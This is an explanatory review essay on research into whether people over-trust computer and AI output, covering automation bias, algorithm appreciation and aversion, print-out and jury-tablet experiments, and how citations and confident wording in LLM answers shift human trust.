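# Do People Believe Computer Output Too Readily? Evidence on Credibility, Automation Bias and the Weight Owed to AI Advice

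## The claim, and what would show that people believe computers too readily

For about half a century, researchers in psychology, law and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether people believe the figures, warnings and recommendations they get from computers more than they should. Suppose a hospital pharmacist is deciding how many vials of a drug to order for next month. The wards used 104 vials last month, but someone swapped two digits, so the pharmacist sees 140. That figure might come in a table from the hospital's stock system or on a slip of paper from a colleague who looked it up. The claim is that the pharmacist will believe the wrong figure more readily if it comes from the stock system, and so will be more likely to order 36 vials too many.

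### Three claims in one

The table and the slip of paper differ in more than one respect, so if a pharmacist believed the table and doubted the slip, that would not prove much. People may believe a figure more because it appears in neat columns on a screen, whoever compiled it. Or they may believe it more because they think a computer worked it out, even if they hear it over the telephone. Both explanations concern only belief. The usual complaint about computers is that this added belief also makes decisions worse.

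In a medium experiment, researchers keep the words and numbers constant and change only the form in which they appear, as a 1976 experiment did with computer print-outs. In a label experiment, they also keep the content constant, but tell one group that a person produced it and another that a computer did. Neither design can replace the other, because a person can write a typed table and a colleague can copy out a computer's answer by hand. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) varied appearance and origin separately. Its 606 participants rated the credibility of short texts that appeared as a ChatGPT answer, a Wikipedia page or plain text. In each format, the text came either from a human writer or from a large language model, the kind of AI system that ChatGPT runs on.

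A comparison that changes several things at once can hide real effects as well as produce false ones. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which people trusted health information from language models more than information from human writers, but thought content more reliable when it was labelled "created by humans" than when it was labelled as AI-generated. Had the researchers compared only honestly labelled AI texts with honestly labelled human ones, these two effects would have worked in opposite directions, and the researchers might have concluded that people hardly care who wrote what they read.

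Testing the claim about worse decisions requires a decision with a known right answer and a computer that sometimes gets it wrong, not ratings of trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour, not a feeling or attitude. Their example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to do otherwise. People may also follow a system to save time or avoid risk, without much faith in it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. People can also believe a computer without relying on it,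 as the pharmacist would if she found the 140 entirely convincing and still rang the wards.

### "Believability bias" and presumed credibility

"Believability bias" is a convenient name, though not an established technical term, for the supposed tendency to believe information more because it is digital or computer-generated, even though its content is the same. Psychologists use the similar term "belief bias" for something unrelated to computers. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* defines it as the tendency to judge a deductive argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of whether the conclusion follows. For example, someone who calls "all birds fly, penguins are birds, so penguins fly" illogical shows belief bias, because the logic is valid and the error is in a premise.

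The nearest established idea is presumed credibility, which comes from Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, a survey of what researchers then knew about belief in computers. Tseng and Fogg define credibility simply as believability. It is a perception, so it belongs to the person who judges and not to the thing under judgement, and it rests mainly on two impressions: that the source is trustworthy (well-intentioned, truthful, unbiased) and that it is expert. They then sort credibility by where the belief comes from:

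- Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source. People assume that friends tell the truth and that car salespeople may not.
- Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through prizes, titles or a consumer magazine's test of tax software.
- Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, as when a web page seems credible because of its visual design.
- Experienced credibility comes from first-hand use, as with a heart-rate monitor that has proved accurate over time.

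A pharmacist who believes the stock table because of its layout is responding to surface credibility, while one who believes it because they think computers do not make slips is relying on presumed credibility. But a pharmacist who has used the stock system for five years without finding an error has experience to go on, and it would be odd to call their trust a bias. Researchers testing for believability bias therefore have to use a system that participants do not already know, or find out what participants know about it.

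Tseng and Fogg reviewed the studies that had directly tested whether people believe computers more than humans, and found no solid evidence that they do. In those studies, people rated computers no more credible than human experts, and in some cases less credible. Tseng and Fogg also quote earlier writers who were confident that computers had an "aura of objectivity" and "superior wisdom", and that people were "in awe" of them.

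That finding deserves attention, but it is narrower than it sounds. Tseng and Fogg cite three studies for it, all from between 1989 and 1996, and a human expert is a high standard of comparison. People might believe a computer no more than an expert and still believe it more than a colleague with a written note. Tseng and Fogg still thought that many cultures assume computers to be highly credible, with or without evidence. They also give a counterexample from the 1970s and early 1980s, when digital measuring instruments began to replace analog ones. Many engineers thought the digital instruments less credible and often preferred to keep their old ones.

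Tseng and Fogg call believing a source that is not credible a gullibility error, and rejecting a credible one an incredulity error. They report, from what they call limited research, that people who lack expertise in a subject tend towards gullibility and experts towards incredulity. They add that many teachers and institutions work to cure gullibility, but nobody outside the computing profession has set out to cure incredulity.

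### Automation bias

A decision aid is any system that gives a person a recommendation, score, warning or answer to use in a decision. Automation bias means relying on its output instead of checking for oneself, and so repeating its errors. Jovchevski and colleagues trace the standard definition to a 1998 study of airline pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which divides the errors into two types. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation although better information contradicts it. For example, the pharmacist orders the recommended 140 vials although the ward records on the desk add up to 104. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the decision aid did not report it. For example, the stock system fails to flag that a drug has run out, and the pharmacist does not look at the shelf.

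The definition requires contrary information to be available. If the pharmacist had no ward records within reach, the same order would be a mistake but not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues add their own distinction between weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary information, and strong automation bias, in which the person has seen it and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence.

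Only the strong form looks much like believability bias. A tired pharmacist who skips the ward records may have no view about computers, and might have skipped them just as readily if given the colleague's slip instead. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that even the word "over-reliance" can mislead about causes, because several different mechanisms produce these errors and the favoured remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. A high rate of commission errors therefore does not show that people find computers especially believable.

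Automation bias now has a legal definition. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only psychological bias named in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page defines it as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of such a system. This definition treats automatic reliance and over-reliance as the same bias, but relying automatically on a very accurate system may not be relying on it too much.

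### Algorithm appreciation, algorithm aversion and the weight of advice

People show algorithm appreciation when they give advice more weight if told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm aversion when they give it less, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, people chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, for example about how well business students had done. The model forecast better throughout. People who had watched it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

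Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, supplied the opposite term and measured the effect with the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice, and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the pharmacist remembers using about 100 vials, sees 140 in the table and settles on 130. The weight is (130 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.75, so the pharmacist moved three quarters of the way to the table's figure. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. The weight is below 0 if someone moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. Logg and colleagues reset such values to the nearer limit. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

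You can't tell from a single weight why a person moved toward the advice, but comparing two groups who see the same advice under different labels can show whether the label mattered. In one of their experiments, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess from a photograph how heavy a person was, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. The advice received an average weight of 0.45 from people who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 from those who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants.

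Aversion and appreciation are less opposed than they seem in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, which still presents them as two opposing narratives. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no record of the algorithm's performance, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had watched the model err. Before seeing any results, people in the earlier studies had either preferred the model or been indifferent.

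### Too readily, compared with what?

None of these measures alone shows that anyone believes a computer too much. The pharmacist who gave the table a weight of 0.75 changed a nearly correct estimate of 100 vials to 130, which was far too high. If the wards had used 140 vials, the same weight would have been too low.

In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues gave some participants the estimate of one randomly chosen person and others an algorithm's estimate that drew on 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's estimate more weight (0.34) than the person's (0.24). The right weight depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with oneself. It is about 0.5 for one stranger's guess, and Logg and colleagues put it at 1 for the algorithm's estimate. So although participants favoured the algorithm, they fell further short of the best weight with it (by 0.66) than with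 the person (by 0.26).

Over-reliance means following advice more than its accuracy justifies, and under-reliance means following it less than its accuracy justifies. Ibrahim and colleagues link these terms to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse and disuse of automation. In experiments, researchers usually score reliance case by case. In their review of reliance measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) count accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. They excluded several studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its answer, because those measures do not distinguish good reliance from bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and changes to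 it. If the person and the AI agree from the start, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI.

An experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss shows how much the standard for excessive belief matters. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of the 560 estimates with help, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. Of those switches, 29 made the estimate better and 38 made it worse, so switching alone does not prove excessive belief.

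Jovchevski and colleagues classify the 38 switches for the worse, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as automation bias. A sceptic can reply that no pathologist knew at the time which switches would turn out badly, and that an unsure person who defers to a good system behaves sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well calibrated depends on what the system can do, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that the AI's training data contain too few applicants with irregular gig-work income, but still accepts its "high risk" label for one of them. Their answer is weaker for a pathologist who, unlike the loan officer, has no specific reason to doubt the system, although deferring did not help overall in that experiment either, with 38 switches for the worse and 29 for the better.

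The sceptic's point grows stronger as the advice improves. If a decision aid is right in 95 cases out of 100, a person who accepts everything will accept five errors, and each will look like over-reliance to an observer who knows the answers. A person who rejects 20 recommendations at random, to show independence, will on average catch one error and reject 19 correct answers. Raees and Papangelis would not call the first person's behaviour appropriate, because that person complies without being able to tell good advice from bad. That seems too severe when nobody could have told the difference. It is fairer to say that people believe too readily when they had the means to spot the error and did not use them, or used them and disregarded the result.

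Outside the laboratory, it is hard to prove that someone has relied too much on a computer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, and that calling a decision biased requires knowing the correct one. In their example, an AI system shortlists job applicants, and its provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. From ten women and ten men, the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the list fails the provider's test, but an overseer may see a difference of one person and judge the process fair. Whether an overseer who accepts the list has relied too much on the AI depends on whose standard of fairness applies. The problem is harder in courts, because the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure.

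## Experiments that keep the content and change how it looks

In *The Impact of Computer Generated Information on the Choice Activity of Decision-Makers*, Luthans and Koester (1976) set out to measure how much information sways people simply because it appears on a computer print-out. They expected the effect to depend on the reader's experience with computers. They reasoned that people who had worked with computers would be suspicious, because they knew the machines' limits and had often found them frustrating, while people without that experience might be in awe of them.

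They tested this on 270 business undergraduates at the University of Nebraska. Of these, 200 were finishing a second-year management course that covered computerised information systems and included a business game run on a computer. The other 70 were first-year accounting students who had never written a program, played such a game or regularly received information from a computer.

The students thought they were taking an aptitude test, with 20 multiple-choice questions and ten minutes to answer them. In 15 questions all five options were wrong. For example, one asked which of five words was misspelled, when all were spelled correctly. In the other five questions every option was right. The experimenter then admitted that the test was hard and gave everyone five minutes to review their answers. Some students did this unaided, while the rest received a list of randomly chosen answers as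 suggestions, either on computer print-out paper or on a white sheet from a mimeograph, a stencil duplicator common before photocopiers. The two lists had the same wording, layout and quality of paper, and the experimenter told both groups that the suggestions came from various sources and might or might not be correct.

Luthans and Koester counted how many answers each student changed. The last two columns of the table show these counts minus the changes that similar students made without any list.

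| Students | No list | Mimeographed list | Print-out | Added by mimeograph | Added by print-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without computer experience | 2.62 | 4.10 | 6.28 | 1.48 | 3.66 |
| With computer experience | 2.66 | 5.82 | 4.45 | 3.16 | 1.79 |

The print-out had about two and a half times the effect of the mimeographed sheet among students without computer experience, but little more than half the sheet's effect among those with experience. The experimenters would have missed both differences if they had ignored experience, because overall the print-out readers changed 5.0 answers on average and the mimeograph readers 5.4. A random list would disagree with a student on about 16 of the 20 questions, so even the most responsive group kept most of its answers.

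The significance tests that Luthans and Koester report compare all three conditions at once, including the students with no list, so they show that the lists mattered but not that the two lists had different effects. The published means and standard deviations allow the two lists to be compared. The advantage of the print-out over the mimeograph was 3.55 answers greater for inexperienced students than for experienced ones, which is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One of the published figures may be wrong, since the test statistic given for the inexperienced students is only about half what their means and standard deviations imply. The reversal holds even if their scores were spread widely enough to explain this discrepancy.

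The design is a bigger problem than the statistics. Researchers cannot assign computer experience at random, so the experiment compared second-year students on one course with first-year students on another, who may also have differed in confidence or in knowledge of business. The "experienced" students had taken one course and played one game, far less experience than a manager who has run a department with print-outs for ten years. Only 20 inexperienced students got the mimeographed list. The score counted every changed answer, even if the new answer was not the suggested one, so a student who distrusted the list and switched to a third option would count as influenced by it.

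Since no suggestion was better than any other, the experiment also can't show that anyone believed the computer too much. The students were guessing, and the print-out affected how much they revised their guesses. The experiment didn't test whether a print-out would override something they knew, which is closer to what researchers later studied with electronic and paper checklists in cockpits. A print-out in 1976 also implied that a computer had at least handled the answers, so some students may have been reacting to where they thought the list came from and not to how it looked.

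In *The Impact of the Computer on the Choice Activity of Decision Makers* (1979), Koester and Luthans thought the result important enough to test again with people who used computerised management information systems at work. The abstract explains why they repeated the study but doesn't report the outcome, so it is not evidence for or against a reversal.

### Tablets in the jury room

Courts have to decide whether jurors should take evidence into the jury room on paper or on a screen. Tait and Rossner's *Tablets in the Jury Room* describes a small experiment from March 2014 with 106 psychology students in Queensland. The students read a five-page account of a bank robbery, with six images, that left it unclear whether the man on the security camera was the accused. They then deliberated in 20 juries of four to six people. Half the juries had the visual evidence on paper and half had it on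 iPads.

Before deliberating, 79% of the paper group and 76% of the tablet group would have convicted. Afterwards, 25% of the paper group and 56% of the tablet group reported a guilty verdict. On a seven-point scale, the paper jurors' estimate of the likelihood of guilt fell from 5.38 to 5.00, while the tablet jurors' estimate rose from 5.45 to 5.85.

A gap of 31 percentage points would matter a great deal in a real court. But Tait and Rossner's test (p = 0.04) treated each juror's decision as independent, even though the six members of each jury had just deliberated together. With ten juries in each group, one or two persuasive students could have produced much of the difference.

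It is also unclear what the tablets did. Tait and Rossner suggest that jurors with tablets may have put their heads down and listened less to one another. They point out that guilty verdicts were less common in paper juries with a dissenter (27%, against 48% where everyone had started out in favour of guilt), but that a dissenter made no clear difference in tablet juries (67% against 78%). These percentages are hard to reconcile with the overall rates, since 27% and 48% cannot average to 25%. The tablet jurors also reported more differences of opinion than the paper jurors, which would be odd if they were ignoring each other. The tablets may instead have made the images more vivid. All the images were prosecution evidence, so this would have hurt the defendant even if no one regarded digital evidence as more reliable.

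Tait and Rossner called their experiment a pre-test and expected smaller differences under realistic conditions. McDonald, Tait and colleagues (2015) did find smaller differences in *Digital Evidence in the Jury Room*. They recruited 152 people from Melbourne's jury pool, with an average age of 45. The jurors watched a one-hour video of a terrorism trial, performed by actors and based on two real cases, and then deliberated in groups of eight to twelve. Each juror had 50 items of prosecution evidence, either in a ring binder or on an iPad that could also send images to a shared screen.

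| | Guilty before deliberation | Guilty after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| iPad | 42.1% | 35.5% |

Neither difference between paper and iPad was significant, and the small one after deliberation favoured the defendant. The jurors' confidence in their verdicts did not differ either. With about 75 people on each side, the margin of error is at least 15 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five or ten points but was unlikely to miss one of 31. Jurors with iPads did work differently. They found images faster and kept flicking through them, while those with binders spent more time looking at each other.

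None of these experiments gave people the same record both as a photocopy and as an entry in a digital archive, which would strictly test whether being digital affects how much people believe it. In the 1976 experiment both groups held a sheet of paper, and the mock jurors saw the same pictures whichever way they received them.

### The search for a "tech effect"

A related worry in the courts is that jurors give more weight to evidence obtained with advanced technology. Lodge and Zloteanu (2020), in *Jurors' Expectations and Decision-Making*, call this the "tech effect". They distinguish it from the better-known "CSI effect", in which television crime dramas lead jurors to expect forensic evidence and to hesitate to convict without it.

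They tested both on 92 people. Each first read one of three invented newspaper articles, about a police force's new computer system, its advances in forensic testing or its charity event. They all then judged a burglary and a murder from short descriptions that included an eyewitness, a piece of forensic evidence and a piece of circumstantial evidence. Which article they read made no significant difference to their verdicts or to their confidence in them.

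Lodge and Zloteanu propose that earlier studies found such effects because forensic technology was still new to the public, and that the effects faded as people got used to it. Their results fit that idea, but their experiment hardly tests it. They did not measure how novel the technology seemed to participants, and a single experiment at one time cannot show a decline. With about 30 people per article, they could also have missed quite a large effect. They varied what people read beforehand, not the evidence itself. Whichever article they had read, more than 75% of participants said they relied most on the fingerprint in the burglary case, and more than 85% on the DNA in the murder case. Participants favoured technical evidence, perhaps with good reason, and reading a newspaper article did not make them favour it more.

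*Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) tested this more directly with an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation, which varied how sophisticated the forensic technology was, whether scientists had tested the method, and how much experience the examiner had. The sophistication of the technology had no effect on how strong people thought the evidence was, but the examiner's background and experience had a strong and consistent effect.

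Novelty would explain part of the 1976 result, since the students who had never dealt with computers responded most to the print-out, but it does not explain why the experienced students responded less to the print-out than to the mimeographed sheet. If familiarity had only removed the novelty, the two lists should have affected them equally, so these students seem to have learned some distrust. Novelty can also lower belief, as it did for the engineers who doubted the first digital measuring instruments.

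### Reference links in AI answers

The closest modern equivalent of the print-out is the way an AI answer is presented. A search company can show the same text with or without source links, coloured highlighting or a note that other users found it helpful. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested such features on 4,927 US adults, using Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text of each answer stayed the same.

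Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 800. One group saw the plain AI answer and the others saw a modified version. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into one trust score.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Change in trust score |
|---|---|
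| Reference links | +0.09 |
| Highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | −0.16 |
| Percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Look and label of an ordinary search result | +0.04 |

These effects are small. A rise of 0.09 is equivalent to one person in eleven raising their score by one point while everyone else's stays the same. The average for user feedback hides a larger difference, because answers with low percentages scored 0.21 points below answers with high ones. The version that looked like an ordinary search result was also labelled as not written by AI, so its slight advantage may come from the label as much as from the look.

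People trusted answers with a bad reference link about as much as answers with only good ones. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced a link with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page, and trust fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02. But this was a weak test, because they replaced only one link per answer, in three of the seven answers compared, and the other links still worked. A reader who tried only a working link would have had no reason to doubt the answer. Still, people who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, and Li and Aral found no sign that this extra attention helped them notice the bad ones.

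A harsher test, however, found that readers do notice bad references when every reference is bad. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in the replies from 1 to 10. The replies came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got web pages that a search engine had found for that reply, while others got pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions, which were unlikely to be relevant. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but people trusted replies with random citations less than replies with valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

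Participants did not check the citations in most replies. They could see a cited page's address by moving the mouse over the citation number, and Ding and colleagues recorded this for 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations, just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, however, 83 did it at least once. People gave lower ratings to the replies whose citations they had checked. Checking may have exposed weak sources, or people may have checked the replies they already doubted. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants chose what to check.

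Readers can reasonably trust an answer more because it has links, even without opening them, since a writer who names sources risks being exposed if the sources don't support the claims. This reasoning fails when a system can attach links effortlessly and regardless of what they contain, as in the random condition. Readers who have learned to take citations as a sign of care will then still trust the answer more than they should.

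Ratings of trust may also predict behaviour poorly. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer to a question about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but there was no significant difference in how much they relied on it. A study this small could have missed a moderate change in behaviour, but the result is still a reason for caution about the effects in AI search, where the main outcomes were ratings and a stated willingness to share.

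### Length, fluency and stated confidence

An answer can also look better just by being longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a language model's answer to a question was to be correct. In the main experiment, 179 people judged answers to 40 questions each. The answer to a question stayed the same, but it could come with a long explanation, a short one or none, and with the words "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the statements without an explanation about nine.

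An extra hundred words of explanation made people more confident in the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference well within what chance could produce.

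A similar gap appears in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). The researchers asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its earlier answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy went from 61% to 63%. Some of the rise may come from practice, since everyone had already done the task once without explanations. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people the same pairs of AI answers with and without explanations and found that trust did not always follow the quality of the answers.

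Length does not always matter, though. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, the researchers made a chatbot's answers warmer or tailored them to the user's situation. Tailoring added about 21 words to an answer, and both changes made the text easier to read, but neither length nor readability predicted how far the chatbot persuaded someone. This was only a side check, because the researchers did not vary length or readability separately. The 21-word difference was also small compared with the hundred or so words in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Even so, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing fluency, since none compared how many people believed clumsy and smooth versions of the same answer.

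Expressions of certainty had a strong and consistent effect. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people believed "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am somewhat sure" more than "I am not sure", with all three models and both kinds of question. However, the model wrote a new explanation for each level of certainty, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of tone. In one physics example, two carts collide and stick together, so they must move at the same velocity. The unsure version gave this correct answer but confused it by discussing the carts' different velocities before the collision, so a careful reader might have doubted the reasoning rather than the tone. Only the bare statements varied the expression of certainty alone.

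Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, removed the content altogether. They gave bilingual people hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They relied on it less when the opening was hesitant. According to earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite, people rely even more on an answer with no expression of certainty than on an emphatic one. A model that just states its answer may therefore seem the most confident, even if its maker didn't intend to convey confidence.

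In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an AI system's high certainty also made people more confident in their own decisions, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation they received made no difference.

An expression of certainty is strictly part of an answer's content, because "I'm certain" and "I think so" mean different things. If it has no connection with accuracy, however, it works only as form, and believing a confident answer more is a mistake. When Rathi and colleagues tested models from 2024, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used emphatic language, while two versions of Meta's Llama were about equally accurate however certain they sounded. A reader who trusted the Llama models more when they were emphatic would have been responding to style.

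When hesitation does coincide with error, people make good use of it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to only an AI partner's wrong contributions. People then accepted 34% of the wrong contributions instead of 59%, while their acceptance of the correct ones hardly moved (74% instead of 79%). This required knowing in advance which contributions were wrong. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, it flagged 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones, and none of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people likewise distinguished right from wrong answers better, although their own answers to the questions did not improve.

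The coloured highlighting in the AI search experiment should be read the same way. Li and Aral told participants that green meant the search engine had found similar content elsewhere, and orange that it had found different content or nothing relevant. Other web pages did contradict the claims marked orange, so participants who trusted those claims less were responding to a fair warning. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours, so the warnings probably account for most of the overall fall in trust, though Li and Aral report that both versions reduced it.

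### Who responds to form

Li and Aral found that reference links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and more among people outside the technology industry than inside it. How often someone used AI made no significant difference to the effect of the links. Frequent users trusted AI answers more in general, with or without links, whereas the computer-trained students of 1976 had been the more suspicious group, so people can evidently use a system often without learning where it fails.

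Rathi and colleagues tested the same bilingual people in Japanese and English and found that they discounted expressions of doubt more in Japanese. Japanese speakers hedge more, so "I think" is weaker evidence of doubt in Japanese than in English. The models also hedged more in Japanese, but the readers' discounting cancelled any protection the extra hedging might have given them. Since the same people responded differently in the two languages, at least part of the effect comes from what they have learned to expect from a phrase rather than from a credulous temperament.

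Knowledge of the subject probably matters more than either. Form had its clearest effects on people who had little else to judge by: students facing questions without a right answer, people asked about a remote capital who saw only the opening words of a reply, and participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, most of whom had no expertise in the questions. When those participants answered multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose differently they did slightly worse than the model. Deferring was sensible for them, even though the length of an explanation was a poor guide to when they should do it. The device made no detectable difference to the Melbourne jurors, who had an hour of testimony and 50 exhibits to consider. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways and none of them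 varied people's knowledge while keeping the rest constant.

This evidence gives little support to believability bias as a general tendency in people. The closest result came from the 106 Queensland students, and the larger, more realistic trial did not reproduce it. Form can shift belief modestly, in a direction that depends on what the reader has learned to associate with that form. A tidy stock table would probably sway a new pharmacist who knows nothing of the ward more than it would sway one who had caught the system in an error last year, and it might have little effect on either if they could check the ward's own records.

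## Experiments that keep the content and change the named author

Label experiments keep appearance the same and change only the named source. Every pharmacist would read the figure of 140 vials on the same slip of paper, and researchers would randomly tell each one either that it came from the stock system or that a colleague had looked it up. Any difference in how much the two groups trusted the figure would then come from their beliefs about its source.

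These experiments measure presumed credibility about as directly as anyone can, because participants have no experience of a source the researcher has just invented. The result also depends on what participants presume about the human named in the other label, who may be anyone from a pharmacology professor to a stranger.

### News under a computer's byline

In the early 2010s, publishers began using software that turned match statistics and company results into short news articles. The programs mostly chose prewritten sentences by fixed rules and filled in the numbers, so they have little in common with the language models of 2026. But their use in real newsrooms made it realistic for researchers to label an article "written by a computer".

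*Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test by van der Kaa and Krahmer, who gave 232 Dutch speakers a computer-written article on football or share prices, with either a journalist or a computer named as the author. The 168 ordinary readers rated the article slightly higher for trustworthiness and expertise when they thought a computer had written it. The other 64, who were journalists, found it more trustworthy under a journalist's name. Van der Kaa and Krahmer suspected that the ordinary readers expected little from a computer, so a competent article may have pleasantly surprised them and led them to rate it higher.

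Graefe and colleagues tested whether readers rate a text more highly when they expect less of it. They gave 986 German readers articles written by a journalist or a program, under true or false bylines. Both kinds of article got lower average ratings under the computer's byline, though the journalist's articles dropped only slightly. If low expectations raised ratings, the journalist's articles should have done better under that byline.

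The text affected readers' ratings much more than the byline did. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each explained, and which named author was rated higher.

| | Credibility | Journalistic expertise | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byline | 0.3% (journalist) | not significant | 1.2% (journalist) |
| Text | 4% (computer) | 1% (computer) | 7% (journalist) |

Readers found computer-written news more credible and less readable, but they were responding to the text rather than the named author. They rated the program's articles as more credible even when they thought a journalist had written them. Other articles might have produced different results, since each kind of author supplied only one report on a second-division football match and one on a car maker's shares. The human share report came from the website of a financial magazine, whose style may have been less sober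 than the program's.

Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, pooled this experiment with 11 others, for a total of 4,473 participants. Where only the byline changed, readers again preferred the supposed journalist, by 0.5 standard deviations for credibility, 0.3 for quality and 1.8 for readability. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average.)

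The figure for readability is hard to believe. Among the 986 German readers, the byline moved readability by only about 0.2 standard deviations. For honestly labelled articles, the pooled gap in readability is 5.1 standard deviations, which would mean that the ratings of human and automated articles barely overlapped. The German readers' average ratings for such articles were much closer, at 2.9 and 2.2 on a five-point scale. Graefe and Bohlken collected both standard errors and standard deviations from the original studies, and confusing the two would produce figures like these. The direction of the byline effect is probably right, but its reported size is unreliable.

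Readers' expectations may explain why the byline hurt readability more than credibility. In *Automated News Better than expected?* (Haim and Graefe, 2017), people expected human-written news to be more readable and of higher quality, but not more credible.

AI-generated news no longer has the poor readability of the early programs' output. *Automated Journalism* covers software from before the spread of language models. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), 599 Swiss participants rated articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or written entirely by AI, and gave all three kinds about equal ratings before learning which they had read. The label still had some effect, because learning about the AI's part did not make people more willing to read AI-generated news in future.

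### Advice from a computer, an expert or a stranger

Deciding whether to take advice is a harder test of belief than rating a football report as credible, because people have to consider shifting their own opinion towards the advice.

In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009), Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups the same forecasts of share prices. One group believed a human expert had made the forecasts, and the other believed they came from a statistical method. People altered the forecasts more, and so gave them less weight, when they believed a statistical method had made them.

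Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite ten years later. When people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. They did the same when forecasting how popular songs would become and how attractive one person would find another, although one would hardly expect people to defer to a machine on such questions. Other researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the outcome expected algorithm aversion.

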